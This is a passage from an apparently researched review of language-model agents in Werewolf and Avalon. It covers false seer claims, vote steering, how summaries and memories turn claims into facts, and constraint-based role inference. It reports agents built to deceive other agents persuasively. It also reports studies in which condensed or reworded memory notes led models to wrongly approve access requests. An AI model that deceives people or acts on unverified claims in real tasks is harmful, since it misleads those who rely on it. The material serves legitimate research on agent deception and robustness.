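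That agent won 66.7% of its 15 games as the possessed, and its Day 1 target was voted out in 11 of the 15 (73%). A random target would be voted out about 20% of the time, since the first vote removes one of five players. In the 13-player track, Watanabe and Kano counted 27 attempts by their werewolves to use the same function, and 25 failed, mostly by a wide margin. Random targets would have done about as well, since the first vote removes one of 13 players. In one of the two successes, all three werewolves had agreed on the target and nobody from the villagers' side voted with them. In the other, players had suspected the target since early in the game.

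Watanabe and Kano suggest two reasons why the tactic worked in only one track. Their werewolves often hinted at suspicion without asking for a vote, and at most two agents in the contest pushed for the same target, compared with four in the experiment. The possessed had also backed its call with an invented seer result, which seems at least as important because it gave the other agents something definite to discuss. The werewolves were instructed to pass as villagers and could offer only their suspicions. The tracks also differ in size and roles, and the contest measured only how often targets left the game, so it can't show which of these differences mattered.

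### Wording and politeness

A speaker can also change the style of a statement without changing its content. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this in seven-player games with two werewolves, a seer, a guard and three villagers. Each agent first decides what to say in a fixed format, such as a recommendation to vote against player 1 and the reason for it. A model then turns this into a sentence, and the other players see only the sentence. The researchers could therefore rewrite the sentence and check that the move in the game stayed the same.

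The researchers played 30 games with one DeepSeek model in every seat and saved the state of each game at the start of each day. They then replayed each day many times. In some replays, they rewrote one player's statements with simpler or richer vocabulary and sentence structure, using a neutral paraphrase for comparison. In others, they made the player's statements blunt or friendly. They also replayed each day without rewriting anything, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They ran 4,335 replays in total.

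Neither kind of rewriting changed how much other agents trusted the speaker. The average effect was at most about 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the margins of error were narrow enough to rule out any effect of practical size. Simpler and richer language each changed about 4 percentage points more of the other players' votes than the neutral paraphrase did, but none of the 15 comparisons in that experiment remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Politeness had no detectable effect on votes.

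These null results apply only partly to false role claims. The vocabulary rewrites covered everything the chosen player said, including role claims, but the researchers did not analyse role claims separately or compare true ones with false ones. They left role claims out of the politeness rewrites because these pose very little threat to the listener's self-image. The tests used one model, and each replay covered one day. Two of the researchers also had low agreement on whether the politeness rewrites kept the original meaning.

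The experiments with Plans 000 and 111 are consistent with this. Watanabe and Kano's speakers varied their arguments as well as their tone, with some promising benefits and others warning of harm, while Li and colleagues held the arguments fixed. Models may respond to an appeal to fear or trust but not to a plainer or more polite version of the same sentence. Wording still carries some information about the speaker. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that werewolves used slightly more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did.

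When Li and colleagues replayed games without rewriting anything, between 14% and 16% of the other players' votes still changed. This may be their most useful result, because it means that a single log like the one with Shion and Servas can't establish that the false claim caused the vote. Measuring the claim's effect would require replaying the same day many times with and without it, which none of the contest studies did.

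### What the speaker stands to gain

A careful listener might also ask what a player wants the village to do. Mittal (2026) tested this indirectly in *Triadic Werewolf* by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out. The Jester tries to look like a werewolf, and if the village votes it out, both the villagers and the werewolves lose.

Each game had ten players: six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal removed the seer so that players would have to rely on behaviour. The same model played every role in a game, and Mittal ran 20 games with each of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. In half of the games, the Jester could read notes from its earlier games.

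The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The werewolves often contributed to their own defeat by voting out the Jester, even though their prompts explicitly warned them not to vote against a player merely for looking suspicious, since that player might be the Jester. They did this on the first day in 60% to 70% of games with GPT-4.1, 30% to 40% with Llama and 20% to 30% with DeepSeek. Each model and setting had only ten games, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a larger run with GPT-4.1 and randomly assigned roles showed the same pattern.

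Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager to check that GPT-4.1 was not simply bad at Werewolf. The villagers won all 11 of these games, versus 35% of comparable games with a Jester. Mittal concludes that the models vote for whoever looks most suspicious without considering what that player would gain from it.

That reading is plausible for the werewolves. They know who their partner is, so any other player who looks like a werewolf must be an innocent player or the Jester, which gives them good reason to be careful. The reading is less convincing for the villagers, who may have had no way to identify the Jester. When Mittal gave the public transcripts to DeepSeek-V3.1 and asked for each player's role, the model identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, no better than a random guess among four roles. Mittal takes this to mean that the transcripts contain no usable clue, but DeepSeek-V3.1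 may have missed clues that were there. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

These games had no seer, so they provide no direct evidence of how voters treat a seer claim. But the possessed in the five-player game has a milder version of the Jester's motive, because a Day 1 vote against it is a vote not cast against the werewolf. A villager who recognizes a false seer and immediately votes it out may be doing what the possessed wanted.

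## Why the conversation history misleads an agent that relies on it

To judge what a self-declared seer stands to gain, a villager has to check the transcript for what that player has said. A liar would also have said "I am the seer", so the transcript proves only that the player made the claim.

Liars also write much of the conversation history. Under the 2025 contest rules, the werewolf and the possessed can make eight of the twenty statements on Day 1 and, if both survive to Day 2, eight of the twelve that day.

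Language models sometimes confuse what was said with what is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines cases in which a model is asked whether a user believes a claim, but checks the claim itself and overrides the user's stated belief. A player who falsely claims to be the seer benefits from the opposite mistake, in which a model treats a claim as true because someone stated it.

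### How a summary turns a claim into a fact

Long transcripts are slow and expensive to process, and they are full of greetings and repetition, so many teams have a model summarise them. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built this way for the 2024 contest. At the end of each day, a model summarises what each player has claimed. The next day's prompts contain this summary instead of the earlier talk, along with the full text of the current day's talk.

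The summarising prompt includes an example in which one player "Claimed to be the Seer", but the next sentence presents as fact that this player "Divined" another to be human. A second player's entry has the same form. A game has only one seer, so at least one of these results must be invented. A third entry lists a player as suspected of being the werewolf, with no accuser named. A model that copies this style will label role claims as claims, but it may present reported results as facts and leave out who made an accusation. This need not happen every time. Tanaka and colleagues also print a summary of a Day 0 in which each claim to be the seer keeps its label.

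*AIWolfDial 2023* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023), the report on that year's contest, describes how a University of Tokyo team used summaries to make its agent less trusting. The team's summariser turned "I AM ABSOLUTELY THE SEER!" into a plain note that Agent 01 claims to be the seer. The team writes that its agent then trusted other players less blindly, but gives no measurements. As an example of the agent's improved logic, the team quotes a statement that Agent 03 "has revealed" Agent 05 as innocent. That wording treats the result as true, and the team does not say whether Agent 03 was the real seer.

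*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how such rewording affects later decisions, using office tasks instead of games. A model had to grant or refuse a worker's requests according to a stored note about her clearance. Two memory products that condense conversations into stored facts rewrote a casual remark as a confident statement in every test, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

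A conversation history can mislead an agent even when nobody has lied. In one test, the worker's higher clearance had once been real, but the memory was never updated to show that it had been withdrawn. The model then wrongly approved 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the correction came in the same conversation, the model wrongly approved none. A summary of a Werewolf game could mislead an agent in a similar way if it includes a player's claim to be the seer but omits the later withdrawal. Okada and Ito's agents sometimes withdraw such claims.

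Naming the speaker may not be enough to prevent this. Kwon also put differently worded notes directly into the prompts of five models. When the note falsely presented the worker's clearance as fact, each model approved 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" made a large difference to only one model, which still approved 47%. When the note presented the clearance as something "a user thinks", none of the five approved any requests. The scenarios were few and hand-built, so these rates describe only those cases, but they suggest that the verb in a summary can matter more than whether the speaker is named.

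### A logged game with a false seer

Tanaka and colleagues present a five-player game played entirely by their own agents. On Day 1, Agent 05, the real seer, correctly reported that Agent 01 was human. Agent 01, the possessed, then claimed to be the real seer and reported that Agent 05 was a werewolf.

Agent 04, a villager, asked Agent 05, the seer, why it had not suspected Agent 01 of being the werewolf if it doubted Agent 01's claim. The question would make sense if Agent 05 had invented its result, but a real seer does not choose what a check shows. Agent 04 then cited Agent 05's "questionable reasoning" when voting against it, and Agent 05 was eliminated with three votes. The prompt still contained the day's full discussion, so a summary cannot explain this misreading.

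Agent 05, the seer, also made a mistake. It voted for Agent 03 because of that player's "silence and lack of contribution", although in the log Agent 03 had spoken in every round and had asked Agent 05 a direct question. Agent 03 was the werewolf, so the vote was correct even though the reason given for it was false.

On Day 2, only Agents 01, 03 and 04 remained. Agent 04 told Agent 01, "you bear the mantle of Seer", and asked what it had learned overnight. Tanaka and colleagues count this as a success for their method because Agent 04 had retained important information from the day before, but that information was a false claim. Agent 04 already had proof that Agent 01's reported result was wrong, because the game had continued after Agent 05 left.

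The log does not show where the error arose. Tanaka and colleagues do not print the Day 1 summary, so it may have stated the claim as a fact, or the model may have misread an accurate summary. Agent 04 could also have used the title without believing it, though Tanaka and colleagues write that it "recognizes" Agent 01 as the seer. They print one sample game, leave out its Day 0, and do not compare it with games played without summaries. (A caption elsewhere in the paper gives Agents 01 and 05 the opposite roles, but it may refer to a different game.)

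Agent 01 then admitted to being the possessed and invited the werewolf to join it. Agent 04 correctly reasoned that, since it was a villager itself, Agent 03 had to be the werewolf, but by then it had one vote against two.

### Claims that an agent invents, loses or misdates

An agent can also be wrong about who claimed which role. In a game that Kano and colleagues analyse in the 2023 report, Agents 01 and 02 both claimed to be the seer. Two turns later, Agent 02 argued as if the rival claimants were Agents 03 and 04, and asked for a vote against Agent 04. The organisers mark this as an error, and the printed log contains no seer claim by Agent 03 or Agent 04.

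However, the log is abridged, and Agent 02 was the possessed, a role that benefits from confusion. A better sign of a mistake is that Agent 02 undermined its own story. It had earlier reported that Agent 04 was human, which rules out the werewolf, but it now said Agent 04 was probably a werewolf or the possessed.

The agent's design may have contributed to the mix-up. One part picked the ten words that seemed most important for guessing roles and passed them to GPT-4. In the team's example, the list contains "divined", "Agent[01]" and "werewolf", but not the name of the player who said them. Nobody traced the mix-up to this step.

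Agents also lose track of role claims. Some in the 2025 contest ignored them. Another 2023 entry, ChatWolf, gave its model only the latest 15 statements, which covers three rounds of talk among five players. The rules allowed up to ten rounds a day, so a role claim from the first round could be missing from the model's input by the fifth.

Timing also matters, even to someone reading the logs afterwards. On Day 2 of the same 2023 game, the werewolf announced, "I'm a werewolf", and in the same turn a villager said it had decided to trust this player. Agents that year could not see statements made in the same turn, so the villager had not seen the confession. One turn later, it called the situation suspicious.

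### Keeping a false story straight

An agent that lies about its role has to plan from its real role while speaking as the one it claims. The organisers of the 2023 contest called this the "duality" of the liar and doubted that language models could keep both the true and the false version of their situation in mind at once, though they had not clearly observed this problem in the game they analysed.

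A team from Watanabe and Kano's laboratory tried to avoid the problem that year by leaving the real role out of the prompt. The team told its possessed agent that it was the seer, and its werewolf agent that it was a villager, so that neither would reveal its real role. The prompt still instructed both to lead the werewolf's side to victory, so the possessed agent had to act as a seer who wanted the village to lose.

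In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu and colleagues describe agents in a seven-player game that knew their real roles but sometimes gave themselves away when playing as werewolves. The model wrote its private reasoning as a werewolf and then, in the same output, its public statement as a supposed villager. Xu and colleagues suggest using a separate model call for each. One werewolf claimed on Day 1 to be the doctor, who protects a player each night, and on Day 2 claimed to have no information from the night.

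The possessed in Tanaka and colleagues' game, Agent 01, made a similar mistake after admitting its role. The werewolf had also revealed itself, and the two had agreed to vote out Agent 04. Agent 01 cast that vote, which was right for its side, but said it suspected Agent 04 of being a werewolf, a reason that fit the story it had just abandoned. The mismatch may have arisen because GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the voting statements in this game, while GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, generated the rest.

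### Storing who said what, and when

A record can prevent some of these errors if each entry keeps the speaker, the day and turn, the exact wording, and any later withdrawal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, similarly treats each memory entry as evidence whose origin, updates and validity should stay open to inspection. For Tanaka and colleagues' game, a short version could look like this:

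| Day | Speaker | What the agent stores | What the game has shown since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 05 | Said that it was the seer and that Agent 01 was human | Nothing yet |
| 1 | Agent 01 | Said that it was the seer and that Agent 05 was a werewolf | The result was false, because the game continued after Agent 05 left |
| 2 | Agent 01 | Said that it was the possessed and had only pretended to be the seer | This fits the false result |

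With the second entry in its prompt, Agent 04 would have had a reason to doubt Agent 01 before the confession.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for long conversations built on a similar principle. It stores original passages, search cues such as names and dates, and factual claims as separate kinds of entry, and every claim must point to at least one original passage. A search may find any kind of entry, but the model that answers the question receives only claims, with their supporting passages and dates. The model is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" if these do not answer the question.

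This memory scored an average of 48.3 out of 100 on 20 dialogues of about 100,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 40.7 for the best of five alternatives. On questions about contradictions, it scored 32.3, compared with 20.6. These dialogues test memory but not resistance to lies. If player A said "I am the seer", the passage would count as support for the claim "A is the seer". In Werewolf, the memory would have to store the claim as "A said on Day 1 that she was the seer".

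The same problem affects a design in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) that saves computation by answering from a summary when the answer is explicit there and starting a slower search only when it isn't. If the summary contains "B is human", the agent would have no reason to search further, even if the only source was a player falsely claiming to be the seer.

### Sorting facts from possible lies

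Xu and colleagues' 2023 agent went further and sorted its record by how much to trust each item. It treated its own role, its night actions, the announcements and the votes as facts. It labelled other players' statements "potential truths" or "potential deceptions", depending on how reliable it rated the speaker.

To rate a speaker, the model guesses the player's role and gives its confidence from 5 (a random guess) to 10 (certain). The reliability score equals this confidence if the model thinks the player is not a werewolf, and 11 minus the confidence if it thinks the player is one. A player whose role it cannot guess gets 6. Statements count as potential truths only if the speaker scores above 6, so the agent treats a player as a possible liar until it is fairly confident that the player is not a werewolf.

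The model also has to cite numbered items from the record as evidence for each guess. If it never cites a statement, the program removes that statement from the record.

This method keeps votes and deaths apart from talk, but the rest depends on the model's guesses. If the model wrongly rates a false seer as reliable, the seer's invented result becomes a potential truth and can support the next wrong guess. Removing uncited statements is also risky, because a remark that seemed empty on Day 1 may contradict a claim on Day 2. The formula would need changing for the five-player game. The possessed is not a werewolf, so an agent certain it had found the possessed would give that player the highest reliability score.

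Xu and colleagues tested a simplified version of their agent with and without this step, in games against the full version. As the villagers, the simplified agent won 22% of games with the step and 16% without it. As the werewolves, it won 61% with the step and 54% without it. The reported uncertainties were 2 to 5 percentage points. Because the step combines the sorting with guessing players' roles, these figures do not show how much the sorting alone helped.

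Later designs moved some of this work out of the language model. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) lists several, including one with a separate module trained on records of human games, one with hand-written rules by Sato and colleagues, and a 2024 agent by Watanabe and Kano that explicitly represents the logical relations among players.

### What an agent would lose by ignoring the talk

Although the transcript is unreliable, it can still help an agent detect a liar. A liar may contradict itself, claim a role only after someone has accused it, or vote against a player it has just defended. An agent should weigh these signs carefully, because honest agents also make mistakes, as the seer did when it complained of Agent 03's silence.

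Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models can learn from the history in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They ran 200 seven-player games between language models and collected 1,224 statements in which one player suspected or accused another. They gave the history before each statement to 40 configurations of open-weight models. Each model took the place of a surviving player on the villagers' side and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the villagers' side) to +3 (strongly on the werewolves' side). It then read the statement and reported how much its view of each player had changed.

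Before reading the statement, the models already gave true werewolves higher ratings than true villagers. The gap was 0.80 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 points for those with more than 10 billion. The history therefore contains evidence that models can use, and larger models use it better. Some of the gap may come from private information, because each model saw everything its player's role allowed.

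The accusations then raised the models' suspicion whether or not they came from an honest player. A direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by an average of 0.98 points if the accuser was on the villagers' side and 0.74 if the accuser was on the werewolves' side. When the model already trusted the speaker, this difference almost disappeared, with suspicions and accusations together producing increases of 0.94 and 0.96 points. A liar who has won a model's trust can therefore raise about as much suspicion of another player as a trusted honest player can. This is a particular problem for a record like Xu and colleagues', which sorts statements by how much the model trusts the speaker.

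The largest models, with 30 billion parameters or more, did resist accusers from the werewolves' side whom they already distrusted. Their suspicion of the target fell slightly, by 0.12 points. Yang and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude, and they left role claims to future work. The models saw their own earlier ratings when they reported a change, which may have influenced their answers.

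Telling a model to distrust its whole record also works poorly. In Kwon's office tasks, models with that instruction referred every request elsewhere instead of deciding, even when the stored note was correct. A Werewolf agent has nobody to refer its vote to. When Kwon gave three models a reliable directory to check the note against, they decided every case correctly. The nearest equivalent in Werewolf is a public fact, such as the game continuing after the first vote.

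### Memory from earlier games

Agents that play each other repeatedly can also remember past games. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents played 188 games of Avalon, 128 of them with memory of earlier games. After each game, the program revealed every role, and each agent wrote comments on its own play and on the other players. In later games, each agent received its last three self-assessments and its accumulated comments on others. Because of the reveal, these memories rest on players' true roles rather than the roles they claimed.

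Favourable comments were associated with greater trust. In a run of 50 games with the same five agents, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" in the comments on the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two players praised most often got 46% more places on mission teams than the two praised least often, or 38% more excluding the times they chose themselves. This compares only four players, and Ellawela gives no matching figure for games without memory.

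Such trust can be misplaced because the program dealt the roles at random each game. With two evil players among five, someone who was good in the last ten games still has a 40% chance of being evil in the next. Some agents noticed this problem, and in game 35 one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

A past record is more useful when it links a player's behaviour to their role. The agents described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games where he was good, and never after games where he was evil. If Bob plays differently in the two roles, the others can look for that difference in a new game. But the agents already knew his role when they wrote their comments, which may partly reflect hindsight.

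Memory may have helped the good side overall. In two matched sets of 60 games, with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without. That difference could be due to chance, and in the five-player games the evil side won six out of ten with or without memory.

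## Working out possible roles from public facts

Every game supplies some public facts that nobody can fake, such as the number of seers or the game continuing after a vote. An agent can use these facts even against new opponents, when memories of earlier games don't help. It can test role claims against the facts by counting the role assignments that remain possible, and an ordinary program can do this count exactly.

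*Werewolf Game Agent by Generative AI Incorporating Logical Information Between Players* (Watanabe and Kano, 2024) describes an agent that splits the work between GPT-4 and a program. GPT-4 picks out role claims from the conversation, and the program works out which roles are still possible for each player. GPT-4 then writes the agent's next statement with those results in its prompt.

### Recording the claims

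The agent numbers every statement in the conversation history. It asks GPT-4 to find statements that reveal a player's role and to return each one in a fixed format, with its number and the player's name. If several statements reveal the same role, GPT-4 should choose the earliest one.

The program then compares the answer with the log. It discards an entry if the number, statement or name is missing, if the number does not exist in the history, or if the quoted text does not match what the player said. This prevents GPT-4 from adding invented statements to the record.

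GPT-4 could still misread a statement that it quotes correctly. If D says, "A is the seer, so let's vote for B," it could record D as claiming to be the seer. Misreadings badly hurt mille, an agent in the 2025 contest that used no language model and instead compared each statement with templates of typical Werewolf phrases. According to Kano and colleagues, it mistook many statements for role claims or seer results, and its rules for guessing roles and voting worked less well than its developer had hoped. It won 34 of its 77 games, including only 5 of 15 as the seer.

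Choosing the earliest statement may cause problems when a player later withdraws a claim, and Watanabe and Kano describe no step for handling withdrawals. However, the program adds new claims to those it has already stored, so a claim from early on Day 1 stays on record even after the agent has summarized that part of the conversation.

### Keeping assumptions apart from facts

The program next compares the number of players claiming a role with the number the game allows. If two players claim to be the seer, at least one is lying, and the agent's prompt gives both names and the correct number of seers. The program warns only about an excess, so it gives no warning if the possessed claims to be the seer and the real seer stays silent.

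When too many agents claim a role, the program treats each claimant in turn as honest and lists the roles this leaves for everyone else. In Watanabe and Kano's example, Agents 01 and 02 both claim to be the seer, and Agents 02 and 03 are known from the game not to be werewolves. If Agent 02 is the real seer, Agent 03 must be a villager or the possessed, while Agent 01 could be a villager, the possessed or the werewolf. The program keeps "villager" among Agent 01's possible roles, so it allows for villagers who pose as the seer.

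A separate list contains only what the agent can be sure of. The program builds it from the rules, the players who have left and the agent's private facts, ignoring the conversation because other players may be lying. If the agent is the werewolf, the possessed or the seer, the program removes that role from everyone else's possibilities, since only one player can hold it. If the agent is a villager, the program can remove nothing at first, because another player is a villager too. The program also adds a real seer's own results and rules out as the werewolf any player who left while the game continued.

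A role claim can therefore appear in the prompt as an assumption but never as a fact. Such a prompt might have helped Agent 04, the villager in Tanaka and colleagues' game who still addressed the possessed as the seer on Day 2. It would have included the confirmed fact that Agent 05, whom the possessed had accused, was not a werewolf. Agent 04 would still have had to connect this with the accusation, because Watanabe and Kano describe a record of role claims but not of reported results.

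### A game from one villager's point of view

Reported results can narrow the possibilities much further. Suppose C is a villager and so starts with the 24 possible worlds counted earlier. Each of the other four players is the werewolf in six of them. By the end of the first round of talk on Day 1, A and B have claimed to be the seer, and D and E have not.

These claims alone rule out none of the 24 worlds, because any player may claim to be the seer and the real seer may keep quiet. To narrow them down, C has to make assumptions about how the players behave.

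C starts by assuming that the real seer has claimed the role. This leaves 12 worlds, in which either A or B is the seer. C then assumes that villagers never pose as the seer, so the other claimant must be the werewolf or the possessed. This leaves 8 worlds. A, B, D and E are each the werewolf in two of them, so each is still as likely to be the werewolf as before anyone spoke.

Next, A reports that B is a werewolf, and B reports that D is human. C assumes that a real seer reports its result truthfully. If A is the seer, B is the werewolf, and D and E are the possessed and the other villager in either order, which makes two worlds. If B is the seer, the werewolf is either A (two worlds) or E (one world), so five worlds remain in total.

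D is human in all five worlds. If A is honest, the werewolf is B, not D, and if B is honest, a real check has shown that D is human. C can therefore rule out D as the werewolf without deciding which claimant to believe. But D is the possessed in two of the worlds, so C still has reason to doubt what D says.

The village now votes out B, and the game continues, so B was not the werewolf. This rules out both worlds in which A was the seer. B was the seer in all three remaining worlds. If the assumptions hold, C now knows that A was lying and that the village has voted out its own seer.

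| What C takes into account | Basis | Worlds left | Worlds in which A, B, D and E are the werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is a villager | Private fact | 24 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| A and B have claimed to be the seer | Public fact that they said it | 24 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| The real seer has claimed the role | Behavioural assumption | 12 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |
| Villagers do not pose as the seer | Behavioural assumption | 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
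| Whichever claimant is the seer has reported a true result | Behavioural assumption | 5 | 2, 2, 0, 1 |
| B has left and the game continues | Public fact | 3 | 2, 0, 0, 1 |

These counts treat every remaining world as equally likely. That is true when the server deals the roles, but it may stop being true once players choose what to claim.

### How much depends on the assumptions

C can see how much each assumption matters by starting with the facts and adding one assumption at a time. B's departure cuts the 24 worlds to 18. If real seers report truthfully, A can't be the seer, and D can't be the werewolf if B was the seer, which leaves 12 worlds. If C also assumes that the real seer has claimed the role, 4 worlds remain, and B was the seer in all of them. Assuming that villagers do not lie removes one more world, in which A is a villager who made a false claim.

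C's conclusion that B was the seer therefore requires the real seer to have spoken, but it doesn't require villagers to be honest. Without the assumption that the seer spoke, 12 worlds remain. In 8 of them, the real seer is D or E, and A and B were both lying.

The night attack may help C further. On C's assumptions, if the werewolf kills E, A must be the werewolf, and if it kills A, E must be. If D dies, the same three worlds remain, and C faces A and E on Day 2. In one of these worlds, A is the werewolf and E is a villager, so C and E can win by voting for A. In the other two, A and E are the werewolf and the possessed, and they can outvote C if they recognise each other. C should vote for A, because A is the werewolf in the only world where C has an honest partner.

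The seven-player games that Li and colleagues used reveal each player's role when that player dies. If the five-player game did this, C would need fewer assumptions. B's departure would prove that B was the seer, even if C had assumed nothing about who would claim the role. Six of the original 24 worlds would remain, or four if B had reported truthfully.

Watanabe and Kano's lists would not give GPT-4 all of this information, because they show each player's possible roles separately and not which roles can go together. After the two reports, for example, A and E each have three possible roles, and B and D each have two. A single list of these roles allows 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, but only five are possible worlds. The list cannot show, for instance, that E can be the werewolf only if A is the possessed. Separate lists for the cases where A or B is honest reduce the 36 combinations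 to 16, but GPT-4 would still have to find the five that are possible.

The missing results also matter after the vote. If the program has no record that A called B a werewolf, it would keep the list that assumes A is the seer and show B in that list as a villager or the possessed.

### When three players claim to be the seer

Suppose instead that A, B and D all claim to be the seer and E does not. As noted earlier, three seer claims clear everyone else if villagers do not lie, so C can trust E completely. Six worlds remain, and A, B and D are each the werewolf in two of them.

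The prompt for Watanabe and Kano's agent includes a tip called the "seer roller", a strategy of voting out seer claimants to catch the impostors. The strategy makes more sense with three claimants than with two, because in four of the eight worlds with two claimants, the werewolf is neither of them.

The conclusion about E reverses if one villager lies. C is one of the game's two villagers. If the other is among the three claimants, E must be the werewolf or the possessed. For example, A could be the seer, B the possessed, and D a villager who claims to be the seer to confuse the werewolf. E would then be the werewolf, and C would have trusted E because of D's lie.

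If C still assumes that the real seer has spoken but no longer assumes that villagers are honest, 18 worlds remain instead of six. By this count, E, whom C had cleared, is now the most likely werewolf. E is the werewolf in six of the 18 worlds, and A, B and D in four each.

A fourth seer claim would reveal the mistake. If A, B, D and E all claimed the role, one of them would have to be a villager, so no possible world would fit C's assumptions and C would know that a villager had lied. With only three claims, C can't detect the mistake this way, because the assumptions still produce six worlds that look consistent.

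A program can allow for this by treating rules as hard constraints and assumptions as soft ones. A hard constraint rules out every possible world that breaks it, while a soft constraint keeps such worlds but makes them less likely. The rule that the game has one seer can safely be a hard constraint, but the assumption that villagers never pose as the seer should be a soft one unless the agent has a special reason to be sure of it.

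*CSP4SDG* (2025) applies this distinction to social deduction games in general. A language model turns the game log into constraints, and a solver rules out role assignments that break the hard constraints and uses the soft ones to score the rest. The method gives a probability for each of a player's possible roles and identifies the most likely complete assignment. It needs no training on earlier games.

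*CSP4SDG* reports that the solver identified roles more accurately than a language model, whether the model worked alone or drew its own conclusion from the solver's probabilities. If this holds for Werewolf agents more widely, it is a problem for designs like Watanabe and Kano's, which calculate the possible roles outside the model but leave the final judgement to it.

### What changed when GPT-4 received the lists

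To compare their agent's statements with and without the lists, Watanabe and Kano first had agents without the lists play complete five-player games in Japanese. They then went back to particular turns in the logs and generated the agent's next statement both ways, so that each version responded to the same conversation.

The evaluation followed one agent in each of two games. It excluded empty statements, greetings and reports of seer results, because the lists played no part in those. Three university students who had played Werewolf rated the remaining statements on four questions. Each version received 54 ratings per question, which means 18 statements if every student rated all of them.

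| What the students rated | Rating | Without the lists | With the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of complex relationships or hypothetical situations | Clear | 12 | 19 |
| | Some | 20 | 17 |
| | Little | 22 | 18 |
| Use of other players' reasoning | Clear | 21 | 10 |
| | Some | 18 | 22 |
| | Little | 10 | 17 |
| | Nothing to respond to | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of what others had just said | Clear | 33 | 25 |
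| | Some | 10 | 19 |
| | Little | 7 | 6 |
| | Nothing to respond to | 4 | 4 |
| Consistency within the statement | Consistent | 43 | 41 |
| | Somewhat consistent | 4 | 8 |
| | Inconsistent | 7 | 5 |

The agent talked more about hypothetical situations when it had the lists, as expected, since its prompt then contained several. It also made less use of other players' arguments, perhaps partly because it changed the subject. When the other agents chatted about films or food, the version with the lists started working out roles instead of joining in as the version without them did.

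The paper swaps the totals in its discussion of other players' reasoning. The "clear" and "some" ratings add up to 39 without the lists and 32 with them, but the discussion gives 39 as the total with the lists. The ratings are probably right, because Watanabe and Kano later conclude that the extra complexity may have reduced the agent's interaction with others.

The drop in clear use of others' reasoning (11 ratings) is larger than the rise in clear mentions of hypothetical situations (7 ratings). With so few statements, the rise could easily be due to chance. The drop could help the village if it made the agent harder for a false seer to mislead, but it would hurt the village if the agent also paid less attention to the real seer. The students did not judge whether the agent suspected the right player, so their ratings don't show which happened.

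As far as the paper shows, the lists also affected only what the agent said. Watanabe and Kano describe adding them to the prompt for statements but not the one for votes, so an agent could reason well in its statement about who might be the werewolf and then vote without seeing the lists.

### Results in the contests

Watanabe and Kano entered their agent in a 2024 Japanese-language contest with four other teams. It won 40 of its 62 games (64.5%), while the runner-up won 33. As a villager, it won 70.8% of the time, the best rate of the five teams. The lists should be most useful in that role, because a villager gets no results of its own and has to work with what others claim. But the lead was small, as the next best team won 66.6% of the time.

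These results do not show what effect the lists had. No version of the agent without them took part, and the agent differed from its rivals in many other ways, including its strategy tips and how it invented results as the possessed. It tied for the highest average score from the judges, but it came third for avoiding contradictions, with 2.75 out of 5, and that is where the lists might have helped most.

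The same two researchers' 2025 agent, whose vote-steering function was described earlier, still extracted role claims and generated possible roles from them. According to Kano and colleagues, it won 47 of 75 five-player games and came second. The winner, CanisLupus, won 49 of 73. Its developer described no separate program for working out roles, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a memo of the agent's inferences and plans and updated it every turn. Character-Lab, which had a separate program for estimating roles, came last with 26 wins in 74 games. The three teams used different language models, so their ranking does not show whether a separate program helps.

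### Rules that replace the model's answer

An agent can also use a program to overrule the language model. Sato and colleagues' agent uses hand-written rules, which check for 14 situations, to choose between the model's sentence and a prepared one.

Sato and colleagues describe two of these situations in detail. One is the end of a discussion, when all the other players have made their voting intentions clear or asked whom to vote for, and the agent announces that there is nothing more to discuss. The other is a dispute over the agent's role, although here the agent is the one lying. If the only player who has claimed to be the seer has correctly identified the agent as the werewolf, the agent claims to be the real seer and reports that its accuser is a werewolf.

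Without this rule, the model gave a much weaker answer. It denied being a werewolf and asked the others to believe it, but it also called its accuser "the seer", in effect accepting the claim it most needed to challenge. Ten volunteers rated the deception in two such situations on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's answers averaged 1.95, and the prepared ones averaged 4.00.

An honest villager can similarly compare a reported result with its own role. Suppose that A claims to be the seer and accuses E, who is a villager. E knows that the result is false, so if real seers report truthfully, A is not the seer. This reduces E's 24 possible worlds to 18. If villagers never pose as the seer, A must be the werewolf or the possessed, and 12 worlds remain. A rule could then have E challenge A's claim instead of only denying the accusation. Neither of the two rules that Sato and colleagues describe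 does this.

The other players would have less reason to be convinced, because a werewolf caught by the real seer would also claim to be a villager. Voting E out would expose A's lie, but it would waste one of the village's two votes.

If an agent uses the same prepared sentences in every game, its opponents can learn which role goes with them, and the sentences may not fit the conversation. *戦略的発話の多様な生成を目指した人狼エージェントの構築* (佐藤, 尾崎 and 横山, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, kept hand-written rules but used them only to choose what the agent should say. GPT-4o then wrote the sentence. The average rating for deception was 4.15, about the same as before, and the wording varied between games.

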